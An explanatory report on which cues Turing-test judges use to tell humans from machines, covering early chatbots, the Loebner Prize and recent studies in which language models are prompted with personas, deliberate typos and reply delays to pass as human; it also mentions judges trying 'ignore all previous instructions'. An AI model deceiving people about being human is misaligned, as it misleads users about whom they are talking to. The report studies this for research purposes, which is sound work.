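# What cues judges rely on when deciding whether a conversational partner is human

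## What does a judge do in a Turing-style test, and how can the cues be studied?

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and then decides whether that partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. For about seventy years, no program passed such a test in a controlled experiment. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have now done so, and in some recent experiments people picked the model as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

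Most of the argument about these results concerns the machines, but the verdicts come from people. A judge (many papers say "interrogator") converses with a witness, who may be a human or a machine, and decides which it is. The judge has only the conversation to go on. Any feature of it that could count as evidence is a cue, such as what the witness writes, how the witness writes it, or how long each reply takes.

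### Turing's game and its two modern forms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a party game played by three people. A man, A, and a woman, B, sit apart from the judge, who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and then declares either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Their answers are typed so that their voices don't reveal who is who. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before, so the benchmark is a human impostor's success rate rather than chance.

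Turing's sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, and he expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. His description of the setup was not consistent. Later in the same paper, a man takes part B, so the contest is between a man and a machine. Researchers have mostly settled on something like that version.

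In a three-party Turing test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges held both conversations on a split screen for five minutes. The machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picks it as the human, and the judges' accuracy is the share in which they pick the actual human.

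Turing also mentioned the game "with the player B omitted", which he compared to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In this two-party test, a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024) used this form in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, again with five-minute conversations. The measure for this form is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges call a given kind of witness human. The pass rate for real people is well below 100%.

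In a two-party test, the judge compares a single conversation with their idea of how people and machines write. They also decide how much oddness to tolerate before answering "machine", and could even call every partner human. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a person, so they don't have to decide how strict to be, only which witness seems more human. But the result then depends on who the human witness is, and a machine can win because that person is curt or peculiar.

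Judges can also work from transcripts, without asking the questions themselves. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) gave 50 people transcripts of two-party conversations. These readers were right 60% of the time, against 64% for the judges who had held the conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers could not see how long the witness took to answer, so their cues came from the words.

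### Cues that judges use and cues that work

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates two ways a cue can matter. In the model, a person infers something they can't observe from signs they can. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer guessing a stranger's age. Brunswik called the correlation between a sign and the real age ecological validity, which this report calls cue validity. The correlation between the sign and the observer's guess is cue utilization, here called cue use. He called how well the guesses match the real ages achievement. Cue use and cue validity can be similar, but they don't have to be.

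In the two-party study, for example, Jones and Bergen found that spelling and grammar errors were among the top reasons judges gave for calling a witness human. The researchers had themselves instructed GPT-4, the OpenAI language model they were testing, to make some of these errors.

A hypothetical example shows how a cue's validity can reverse while judges keep using it in the same way. Suppose typing errors appear in 40% of conversations with humans and 10% of conversations with machines, and judges say "human" after 80% of conversations with an error and 50% of those without. The cue is valid and judges use it in the right direction, so they call 62% of the humans and 53% of the machines human. Now suppose someone rewrites the machine's instructions so that errors appear in 60% of its conversations. If judges respond to errors as before, they still call 62% of the humans human, but they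 now call 68% of the machines human, because errors have become more common in conversations with machines than in conversations with humans.

Judges in Turing tests have little chance to learn which cues to trust. According to *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, people become accurate when repeated exposure brings the weight they give each cue into line with its validity. In the three-party study, for instance, Jones and Bergen gave participants no feedback after each round, so judges who used a bad rule could not find out that it was bad.

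### Three kinds of evidence about cue use

The easiest way to learn which cues judges use is to ask them. After giving a verdict, the judge types a sentence of explanation, and researchers sort these explanations into categories (Rathi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, for the sorting). The explanations are good evidence of what judges believe about people and machines but much weaker evidence of what produced the verdict, because judges write them when they already have a decision to justify. Some judges cannot name any cue and write that they "can just tell".

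The texts are also short and general. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on tasks in three-member text chats, with undisclosed AI agents among the teammates. Afterwards, they asked participants to give an impression of each teammate and judge who was human. The impressions averaged 12 words, and about 60% belonged to a single topic of general remarks about seeming human or fluent.

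Different judges can interpret the same cue in opposite ways. In the 2024 two-party study, one judge was 100% confident that a witness was human, saying the witness took a while to google Addis Ababa. Another was 100% confident that a witness was an AI, citing slow replies and a refusal to name a home town. Both were wrong, since the first witness was GPT-4, whose messages the researchers had delayed so that it would not answer at superhuman speed, and the second was a person.

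Researchers can also measure features of each conversation, such as reply time or how often the witness uses negations, and test which of them are associated with which verdicts, instead of relying on what judges say. Yan and colleagues did this for 1,282 verdicts and found that when a teammate's average reply time was one standard deviation longer, the odds of an "AI" verdict were about 19% lower. But all the measured features together predicted the verdicts very poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.018, where 0 would mean that the features add nothing.

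Links of this sort can reveal cues that judges use without knowing it. Researchers can also put the same features into a second model that predicts whether the witness was actually human, which measures cue validity, and compare the two models directly. But judges may rely on a cue even when its link to their verdicts is weak in pooled data. If half of them read a slow reply as human and half read it as mechanical, like the two confident judges above, the average link is near zero even though they all used the cue. A strong link may also be due to something the researchers didn't measure that varies with the cue.

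It is also hard to tell whether asking a particular question makes judges more accurate. In the two-party study, judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they probably made the accusation because they had already worked out that the witness was an AI. In the three-party study, the most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but Jones and Bergen point out that skilled judges may simply be the ones who think of doing that.

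To find out whether a feature changes verdicts, researchers have to vary it and compare the results. In the three-party study, GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, had a win rate of 36% when its instructions did little more than tell it to convince the judge that it was human, and 73% when they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang. Rathi and colleagues saw a similar spread among their transcript readers, with GPT-4o's pass rate at 30%, 64% and 84% under three different sets of instructions. Each comparison used the same underlying model throughout, so the instructions must account for the difference.

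Instructions to adopt a persona change vocabulary, tone and attitude all at once, so researchers who test the persona as a whole cannot tell which change the judges responded to. A clean test of typing errors would give two groups of judges the same replies, with the errors left in for one group and removed for the other. This would show whether errors affect verdicts, but not whether the judges noticed them. To find that out, researchers have little alternative to asking the judges.

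An experiment can also show that a feature affects something other than detection. Yan and colleagues made their AI agents either supportive or contrarian. Participants trusted the contrarian agents less (4.87 on average, against 5.57 for the supportive ones), so the manipulation had an effect. But they were no better at telling one type of agent from a human than the other.

### Measuring whether judges can tell

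We need to know how well judges do overall before asking which cues work, and pass rates are easy to misread. In the two-party study, judges were slightly able to tell GPT-4 from a human. They called 67% of the human witnesses human, compared with 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.017), and 22% of the witnesses that were ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen concluded that people could not tell GPT-4 from a human because 54% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. But 50% is the right benchmark only if judges say "human" half the time when they are talking to humans, and these judges said it more often than that.

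Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell two things apart and how readily they give one of the answers. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but discriminate old items from new ones equally well. Their scores differ only because the second person says "old" more readily.

Applied to the Turing test, the theory supposes that every conversation leaves the judge with an impression of humanness that can be weak or strong. Impressions from human witnesses spread out in a bell curve, and impressions from machines spread out in another. The judge sets a cut-off, the criterion, and says "human" to anything above it. Let H be the share of humans whom judges call human, and F the share of machines that they call human. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory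 measures*, give these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 0 when judges cannot tell humans from machines. The bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the peaks, and it is negative when judges lean towards saying "human".

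For GPT-4, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.54) is 0.10, which gives a d′ of 0.34 and a c of −0.27. The two curves overlap by about 87%. For ELIZA, z(0.22) is −0.77, so d′ rises to 1.21 and the overlap falls to about 54%. The bias, c, rises to +0.17 because ELIZA's curve lies further down, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. The judges did not become stricter with ELIZA, since both calculations use the same 67% figure for humans.

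A three-party test needs a different formula, because the judge compares two impressions and has no use for a criterion:

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

This rearranges an equation in Stanislaw and Todorov. The √2 is there because the difference between two noisy impressions is noisier than either one. Turing's 70% would correspond to a d′ of about 0.74. Here are the results of the two studies on the common scale:

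| Machine | Test | Result | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | two-party | H = 67%, F = 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| ELIZA | two-party | H = 67%, F = 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| ELIZA | three-party | accuracy 77% | 1.04 | – |
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | three-party | accuracy 27% | −0.87 | – |

The formulas for these figures assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling people only when their biases and abilities are comparable. In the two-party study, each judge gave only one verdict, so pooling is unavoidable. The second decimal place is therefore not very reliable. The minus sign in the last row doesn't depend on these assumptions, because any accuracy below 50% produces one.

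A d′ near zero means that judges did not reliably distinguish humans from machines. Yan and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.117 in their group chats, with a margin of error that includes zero. Even so, a score near zero would not prove that judges were guessing at random, because a judge who confidently follows a worthless cue would get the same score. In the two-party study, judges who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average.

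GPT-4.5's value of −0.87 reflects the fact that judges picked the model as the human in 185 of 254 rounds, where guessing would have produced about 127. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people giving the opposite response to the one they intended. Neither explanation is believable here, because the gap is so large and the model won 69% of rounds with undergraduates and 76% with people recruited online. More likely, the two witnesses struck the judges as different, by almost as wide a margin as ELIZA and its human opponents did, but the judges took the difference as evidence for the wrong witness, as in the invented case of the machine that makes too many typing errors. Reversing every verdict would have made the judges right 73% of the time, whereas reversing random guesses would have left them right about half the time.

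## What did judges go by before language models?

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, some judges mistook programs for people even though the programs could barely follow a conversation. The most successful programs each played a character who wouldn't be expected to give good answers, such as a therapist who only asks questions or a boy writing in his second language.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what clients say so that they find their own answers. The program searches each sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. A rule attached to that keyword cuts the sentence into pieces, swaps the pronouns in one piece and puts it into a ready-made question. For example, the program can turn "I am worried about my exam" into "How long have you been worried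 about your exam?" without any information about exams. A rule for "I am" can keep everything after those two words and change "my" to "your". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

The therapist role made these replies acceptable. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's replies also tended to stay on the subject, because they consisted largely of the user's own words.

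Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, retells the story that Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew ELIZA was a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. People now call this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities. Because she already knew what ELIZA was, the story is not evidence about people's judgments of whether a partner is human.

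Seibel also describes a case closer to a Turing test. In 1991, forty people answered an advertisement for helpers at a contest in Boston, and the interviewers had them chat with ELIZA on a laptop that wasn't wired to anything. Over half said afterwards that they had talked to a human, and one applicant, Rose-Ann San Martino, left unsure. ELIZA did much worse in the 2024 two-party study. Most of the 1991 applicants had probably never used a chatbot, so they didn't know what a program's mistakes look like.

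### PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY, a program to simulate a patient with paranoia. It was more elaborate than ELIZA, with variables for fear, anger and mistrust that changed in response to what the interviewer typed. Colby (1972) tested it in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*. Psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients and tried to pick out the program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that they did no better than chance.

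Computer scientists who read the transcripts had no more success. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 60%). In another test, ten psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient over a terminal, for 30 to 60 minutes at a time, and five correctly identified the program. That result barely narrows down the psychiatrists' accuracy, since five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The larger sample of computer scientists makes an accuracy much above 60% unlikely for that group.

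However, the transcripts came from psychiatric interviews. The interviewers asked diagnostic questions, and readers could not ask different ones.

According to Shieber, the usual explanation for the result is that paranoid patients often ignore questions and give irrelevant replies. In lens model terms, irrelevance had little cue validity in this test because both the patients and the program produced it. The psychiatrists had lost one of the best cues for detecting a program of that period, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they were gullible.

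Weizenbaum responded with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that ran on a typewriter with no computer attached and never responded to the user. He was arguing that a machine can match people perfectly if the researcher chooses people who give the judge almost nothing to go on. Colby's group also objected to the human-or-machine question, but because they couldn't learn from the answer how to improve their model.

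### The rules of the Loebner Prize

The contest recruiting in Boston was the first Loebner Prize. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event, which took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

Epstein (2009), in *The Quest for the Thinking Computer*, writes that the committee "took great pains to protect the computers". Judges had to stick to the topic posted at each terminal. The committee recruited them through newspaper advertisements and chose people with no expertise in computer science. It also forbade "trickery or guile" and told judges to respond as they would to another person. Shieber, who served as a referee, recalls a proposal to allow only remarks one might make to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge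 could ask whether Washington has any zoos but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

These rules removed many of the questions that would have exposed a program. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat objected in Discover (1992) that restricting the questions makes it harder to tell whether something is intelligent. Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, had argued in 1985 that tacit limits on judges' questions lead people to overestimate computers.

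Ten judges conversed through eight terminals, six running programs and two operated by people. Equipment failures had kept two more people from taking part. Epstein puts the length of each conversation at about 13 minutes, while Shieber says seven. Each judge then ranked the terminals from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The program with the highest median rank won, regardless of where the judges drew the line.

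The two people came first and second in the overall ranking. The judges gave 60 verdicts on programs and got eight wrong. Five of those mistakes were about one program, "Whimsical Conversation" by Joseph Weintraub, which won that year's $1,500 prize. Colby's new entry, on relationship problems, fooled two judges, and a simulated seven-year-old fooled one.

The judges called the human witnesses human in 17 of 20 verdicts, which allows a rough comparison with the recent studies. For the six programs together, d′ is about 2.2, so judges could tell most of them from people quite easily. For Weintraub's program, the 1991 winner, it is about 1.0, slightly below ELIZA's 1.21 in 2024. With only ten judges this is a very loose estimate, but it suggests the program was roughly as hard to tell from a person as ELIZA.

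The committee ran four contests. In *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), Epstein explains that it disbanded before the fifth because its members objected to rule changes that Loebner wanted. From 1995 judges could talk about anything. The format and the number of judges kept changing. In one contest, described by a human witness in Salon (1997), five judges ranked five programs and one person. The last contest was held in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000. That year, members of the public chatted with programs that they already knew were programs.

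### Why did the whimsical program win?

Weintraub's program was a version of PC Therapist, a commercial product. It stored thousands of quotations and jokes and had some rules for turning the judge's sentences into replies, much as ELIZA did. These rules often went wrong. When one judge said that the whimsy of a poet is one thing and most people's whimsy is another, the program asked how the judge knew this and repeated the whole sentence. The judge asked whether it was repeating things for laughs. The program replied that it did sometimes repeat itself, perhaps because it couldn't find its electronic organizer.

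A reply like that would have been a failure on a terminal labelled "Burgundy wines". Shieber argues that "whimsical conversation" is a style rather than a topic, and that Weintraub's version of it was a series of irrelevant remarks. Nonsense therefore fit the program's label, and when a reply happened to be relevant, the judge could take it as a sign of a real person. Epstein gives much the same explanation, saying that people allow jesters great latitude, as they do young children and absent-minded professors.

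Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse". Evasiveness could not identify PARRY because its human rivals were also evasive. In 1991, though, Weintraub's program competed against two people who talked sensibly about Shakespeare and women's clothing, so irrelevant replies were still a valid cue, but five judges failed to act on it.

Besides excusing a program's mistakes, jokes may make it seem human. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester suggest that frivolous replies fool ordinary judges because the public expects computers to be literal-minded and logical, so a judge who sees a joke assumes no computer could have made it. If so, humour was one of the first socio-emotional cues to mislead judges, but nobody at the contest tested the idea.

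A second advantage of Weintraub's program was that judges saw its messages appear one keystroke at a time, with typing errors and corrections. Epstein says that it was the only program to imitate human typing well. Seibel describes another entry that tried to do this, but it made an error, backed up and then typed the correction ten times faster than any human could. Weizenbaum had argued during the planning that simulated typing was trivial and irrelevant. Although it was irrelevant to intelligence, it may have influenced the judges a good deal.

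### Which breaches of conversational rules look human?

The philosopher Paul Grice offered a more general way to describe what these programs got wrong. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what the conversation needs. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
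- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, used conversations from the Loebner Prize to study how breaking Grice's conversational maxims was related to a program's success in passing for human. The effect varied by maxim. They concluded that the greatest challenge in building a conversational program would be making it cooperate in Grice's sense.

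The 1991 transcripts contain many breaches that looked mechanical. When a judge asked the program on dry martinis what gin is made of, it replied that it wasn't sure. It also failed to answer the next four questions, and its last two replies were identical. These replies broke the maxim of Quantity by giving too little information, and Epstein calls the verbatim repetition "a dead giveaway". The simulated seven-year-old broke the maxim of Relation. San Martino, who became one of the ten judges, asked it about maths and then about learning to read, and both times it replied that acts are the way we make changes. Giving too much information could also look mechanical, as when three judges took the human Shakespeare expert for a computer.

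Weintraub's program broke the maxims of Relation and Manner at least as often, but half the judges thought it was human. Grice's theory suggests that this is because listeners usually look for a purpose when a speaker openly breaks a maxim, rather than deciding that the speaker has malfunctioned. Irony and many jokes work this way. The judge who asked whether the program was repeating things for laughs was looking for such a purpose. The same breach can therefore look human or mechanical, depending on whether the judge can think of a reason why a person would commit it. The label on Weintraub's terminal gave judges a reason in advance, but a person has no obvious motive for telling a stranger twice that acts are the way we make changes.

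This interpretation rests on a few transcripts and would need testing with the same breach under different labels. It explains why a rule such as "irrelevant replies mean a machine" would identify most of the 1991 programs but not the winner.

### A human witness tries to seem human

Brian Christian, an American writer, took part in the 2009 Loebner Prize as a human witness and described the experience in "Mind vs. Machine", an article for *The Atlantic*. He set out to win the "Most Human Human" award, given to the human witness who most convinced the judges, and he won it. He thought one or two interesting remarks wouldn't be enough, so he tried to make the exchange as interactive as possible, with each message responding to the last.

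Christian's article includes a story, described there as an urban legend of AI, that shows why the thread of a conversation matters. A well-known researcher was demonstrating a robot that understood language to an audience of Texas bankers. The bankers noticed that the robot kept answering the question the researcher was about to ask. Each answer was fine by itself, but the whole exchange was scripted. Programs like Weintraub's had a similar weakness, because a stored joke can be funny but unrelated to the judge's message.

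Christian's strategy suited 2009, when programs could retrieve good stored sentences but had trouble staying on a subject. His award doesn't show that the strategy convinced the judges. He was only one participant, he was trying hard, and the judges may have liked something else about him. His account is best read as an informed guess about which cue was valid at the time.

### Eugene Goostman

The last famous result before language models came from Eugene Goostman, a program that three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It simulates a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, one of the three, chose that age because a 13-year-old knows some things but not everything. Judges could attribute gaps in the boy's knowledge to his age, and bad grammar and misunderstandings to English being his second language.

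In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, 30 judges held five-minute conversations with five programs, talking to a human at the same time as each program. One of them, Eugene Goostman, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He treated Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark of 30%, which Turing never proposed. The result was also weak evidence that the program could reliably reach 30%. Ten judges out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 53%, and the same program had scored 29% at a similar event two years earlier.

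The computer scientist Scott Aaronson talked to the program shortly after the announcement. When he asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, it replied that it couldn't choose right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested something between two and four, perhaps three, added a smiley and asked about his job. The program's persona, a 13-year-old from Odesa, could excuse clumsy grammar or ignorance of history, but a 13-year-old knows that Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox. On such questions the program fell back on jokes and changes of subject. Aaronson already knew he was talking to a program, so his conversation doesn't show what the judges in London would have concluded from the same replies.

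### What can these contests prove?

A few clear cases from the contests are enough to show that some people will take a very simple program for a human, even when many of its replies make no sense. Finding out which cue misled them is much harder. The Loebner Prize was never a controlled experiment, as Shieber pointed out, and Weintraub's program had the whimsical label, the jokes and the realistic typing all at once.

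Later contests come close to testing whether the "whimsical" label mattered. In 1992 the committee, worried about what had happened, favoured programs with a clear subject. Weintraub won again, and Shieber notes that his topic this time was "men vs. women". Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports a third win, under "Liberal or Conservative", with one judge rating the program as more human than two of the people. So the program could win without the word "whimsical" on its terminal. But it had only two rivals in each of those years, and it could beat them without convincing the judges. Even so, Education Week (1994) reports that several judges mistook a program for a person in 1992.

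Some of the verdicts in 1991 may not have reflected what the judges believed. The judges knew that people operated at least two of the terminals, and after the equipment failures the number was exactly two. A judge who ranked a person too low therefore had to count a program as human to follow the instructions. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the eight mistakes, and that two judges had ignored the instructions anyway by counting just one terminal as human. Shieber didn't find that reassuring, and two of eight is a large share.

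The audience watched the same conversations on large screens, and 77 of its members handed in forms. Only five of them thought Weintraub's program was human, compared with half of the judges. Epstein suggests that the audience did better because its members could talk to each other. They also didn't have to keep a conversation going, which may have made it easier to notice when a reply didn't follow.

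Epstein and a student, James Pabelico, later tested whether word length, sentence length, the number of prepositions or several readability formulas predicted the judges' ratings, and found that none did. On one readability scale, Weintraub's program scored 2, the two people scored 3 and 4, and Colby's program scored 6. This was an early attempt to measure cue use, but with only eight terminals to compare, it could have detected only a very strong effect.

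Few of the judges' own reasons survive. San Martino told Seibel that the two biggest giveaways were that programs repeated their answers and didn't answer the questions. Weintraub's program did both, yet San Martino said she felt it had a personality and felt "a sort of sadness" on learning that it wasn't a person. If that means she had taken it for human, then the giveaways she named didn't decide her verdict on this program. One judge's recollection can't establish how common this is, but it is the earliest sign in these contests that the cues judges report may differ from the ones that influence them.

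The weakness of the programs also limits how far the results apply to later machines. San Martino's two giveaways were good cues in 1991 because most programs couldn't avoid repeating themselves or leaving questions unanswered. A modern language model can answer a question about what gin is made of, so a judge usually can't identify it by waiting for it to dodge the question.

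## What reasons do judges give when the machine is a modern language model?

A language model can answer most factual questions and keep to the subject, so judges need other ways to tell it from a person. Three studies by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, published between 2023 and 2026, provide the fullest record of the reasons judges give. Most of the reasons were about how the witness wrote, how the conversation went or what sort of person the witness seemed to be, and few were about what it knew or how well it reasoned.

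### The public experiments of 2023

An earlier mass experiment was "Human or Not?", a public web game by Daniel Jannai and colleagues. Players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model, then guessed which it was. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), players guessed correctly 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% when it was a machine, which gives a d′ of about 0.87. They therefore told the two apart better than judges in the 2024 study told GPT-4 from people (0.34), but less well than those judges told ELIZA from people (1.21).

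The game measured people's judgments only roughly. Players had only 20 seconds for each message, which left no room for complicated questions. Each player was both judge and witness, so people spent part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human. The game also didn't include a simple program such as ELIZA for comparison, so a wrong guess could mean either that the model was convincing or that the player wasn't paying attention.

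Jones and Bergen tried to fix these problems in a public test on their own website. A human judge talked for up to five minutes with a witness, who was either a person or a machine. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, and 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. The researchers discarded 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been machines, because users said such a run made them expect another machine. They also discarded 11 games in which the judge said they knew the witness personally (some were sitting in the same room). That left 4,730 games.

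The machines were ELIZA and 45 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, which differed in their instructions and settings. The website's software gave more games to the versions that were doing well, so the best version of GPT-4 played 855 games while some others played about 20. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% for the worst version to 49.7% for the best, compared with 66% for people and 22% for ELIZA. For the best version d′ is about 0.42, so judges could still tell it from a human slightly better than chance. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous.

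They also thought judges were biased towards answering "machine", perhaps because they assumed few humans were online. The assumption was correct, since only 793 of the 4,730 witnesses, about one in six, were human.

Jones and Bergen sorted the 709 reasons that judges chose to give in the first 2,000 games by hand. Of these, 35% concerned linguistic style and 27% concerned social and emotional traits. Judges who called a witness a machine often complained that it was too informal, that its slang sounded forced or that it was boring and generic. Those who called a witness human mentioned spelling errors, a humanlike tone, humour or a refusal to cooperate.

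Judges often gave informal tone as a reason for calling a machine human, but rarely gave that reason for an actual person. They were more likely to mention a believable backstory when judging a person than when judging a machine.

Most games had no stated reason, so the 709 reasons probably overrepresent judges who had something definite to say. In the early games, the software also gave the models no home city and told them the time only in Coordinated Universal Time, which could have caused mistakes that later versions didn't make.

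### The preregistered test of 2024

The second study was more controlled. Jones and Bergen preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played only once. One group acted as human witnesses, and the software randomly assigned everyone else to question one of them, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. After exclusions and a little extra recruitment, the study had 402 verdicts.

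Judges called 50% of the GPT-3.5 witnesses and 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses human. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would do better.

The researchers tried to remove cues unrelated to the conversation. Judges waited about as long to meet a machine as to meet a person. A typing animation appeared after two to five seconds for both, and nobody could paste text into the chat. The machines delayed each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply, 0.03 seconds per character of the judge's message and a random amount of "thinking" time. A 30-character reply to a 40-character message would take a little over 11 seconds before any thinking time. In the public test, which used a similar delay, judges had cited slow replies as a sign of a human about as often when talking to machines as when talking to people.

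This time 43% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, 24% socio-emotional cues, and 10% knowledge and reasoning. When judges said "human", they most often cited a humanlike or informal tone, plausible answers, or errors. When they called a GPT model a machine, they most often said that it was forcing a persona, was too informal, or lacked personality. They made the same complaints about people they mistook for machines. With ELIZA, they complained mostly that its answers were unnatural or ignored the context.

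Jones and Bergen revised their persona prompt after studying transcripts and verdicts from the public test. They instructed the model to act like a slightly sassy young person who types in lowercase, misspells words and doesn't know much, but not to overdo any of this. They also banned dated slang such as "mate", whose overuse is one of the examples of a forced persona in their own list of reasons. A complaint that was common in one study could therefore become rarer in the next because the researchers had removed its cause, even if judges disliked forced slang as much as before. The human witnesses were told only to convince the judge that they were human.

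In the final version of the paper, Jones and Bergen, with two more co-authors, added a second experiment with undergraduate participants. GPT-4o, using the same persona prompt, had a pass rate of 77%, compared with 71% for people. This was their first two-party result in which a machine did better than the humans, although the d′ of about −0.19 is close to zero.

### The three-party test and its longer replication

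In the third study, judges chose between a person and a machine. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, so many witnesses had already tried judging. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. They tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, with ELIZA and GPT-4o as weaker opponents.

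They later ran a preregistered replication with 15 minutes per game instead of five. It involved 205 people from Prolific and 396 games, and judges could not end a game early. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt. The typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22. The win rates were as follows:

| Machine | 5 minutes, undergraduates | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
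|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

LLaMa won 56% of its five-minute rounds overall. It beat the Prolific witnesses nearly two-thirds of the time but lost to the undergraduates slightly more often than it won. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as current slang or places to eat lunch on campus. The witnesses' ages may also have mattered. The persona was a young person who uses slang, and the undergraduates were 21 on average while the Prolific participants were 39, so the students probably sounded more like the persona. Nobody has tested this explanation.

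In the longer games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 rounds (59%), which is barely distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple tests; d′ about −0.33). LLaMa's 56% is not distinguishable from guessing. ELIZA did worse than it had with the Prolific group in the shorter games. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the model changed too.

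### What did the judges ask about?

Judges seldom asked the kind of question that Turing had in mind. In the three-party study, they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, even though that category included current events. They made small talk in 61% of games, for instance by asking about the witness's day or job. In 50% they asked about social and emotional matters, including opinions, feelings, humour and experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested whether the witness knew about its situation, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window.

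Undergraduate judges were more likely than judges from Prolific to ask logic and maths questions. The Prolific judges were more likely to ask about emotions or to try to get the witness to say something taboo.

Judges in the earlier studies also preferred small talk, but by less. In a sample of 783 games from the public test, small talk accounted for 27% of the codes, and knowledge and reasoning for 23%. In the 2024 study the figures were 36% and 13%. These figures are weak evidence that judges lost interest in knowledge over those years, because the studies differed in who took part and how the tests were run. The public test attracted volunteers from social media, who may have come to try out clever questions on a chatbot, while the later participants were paid or received course credit. Judges in the three-party test also held two conversations per game, which left more room for several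 kinds of question. That study's percentages add up to well over 100 because one game could count in several categories.

Judges may make small talk without thinking that it exposes machines. In all three studies the judge had to send the first message, and most people open a chat with a stranger by asking how their day is going. The answers still give judges other cues, such as how the witness spells, whether they joke and whether they ask anything back.

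### The stated reasons side by side

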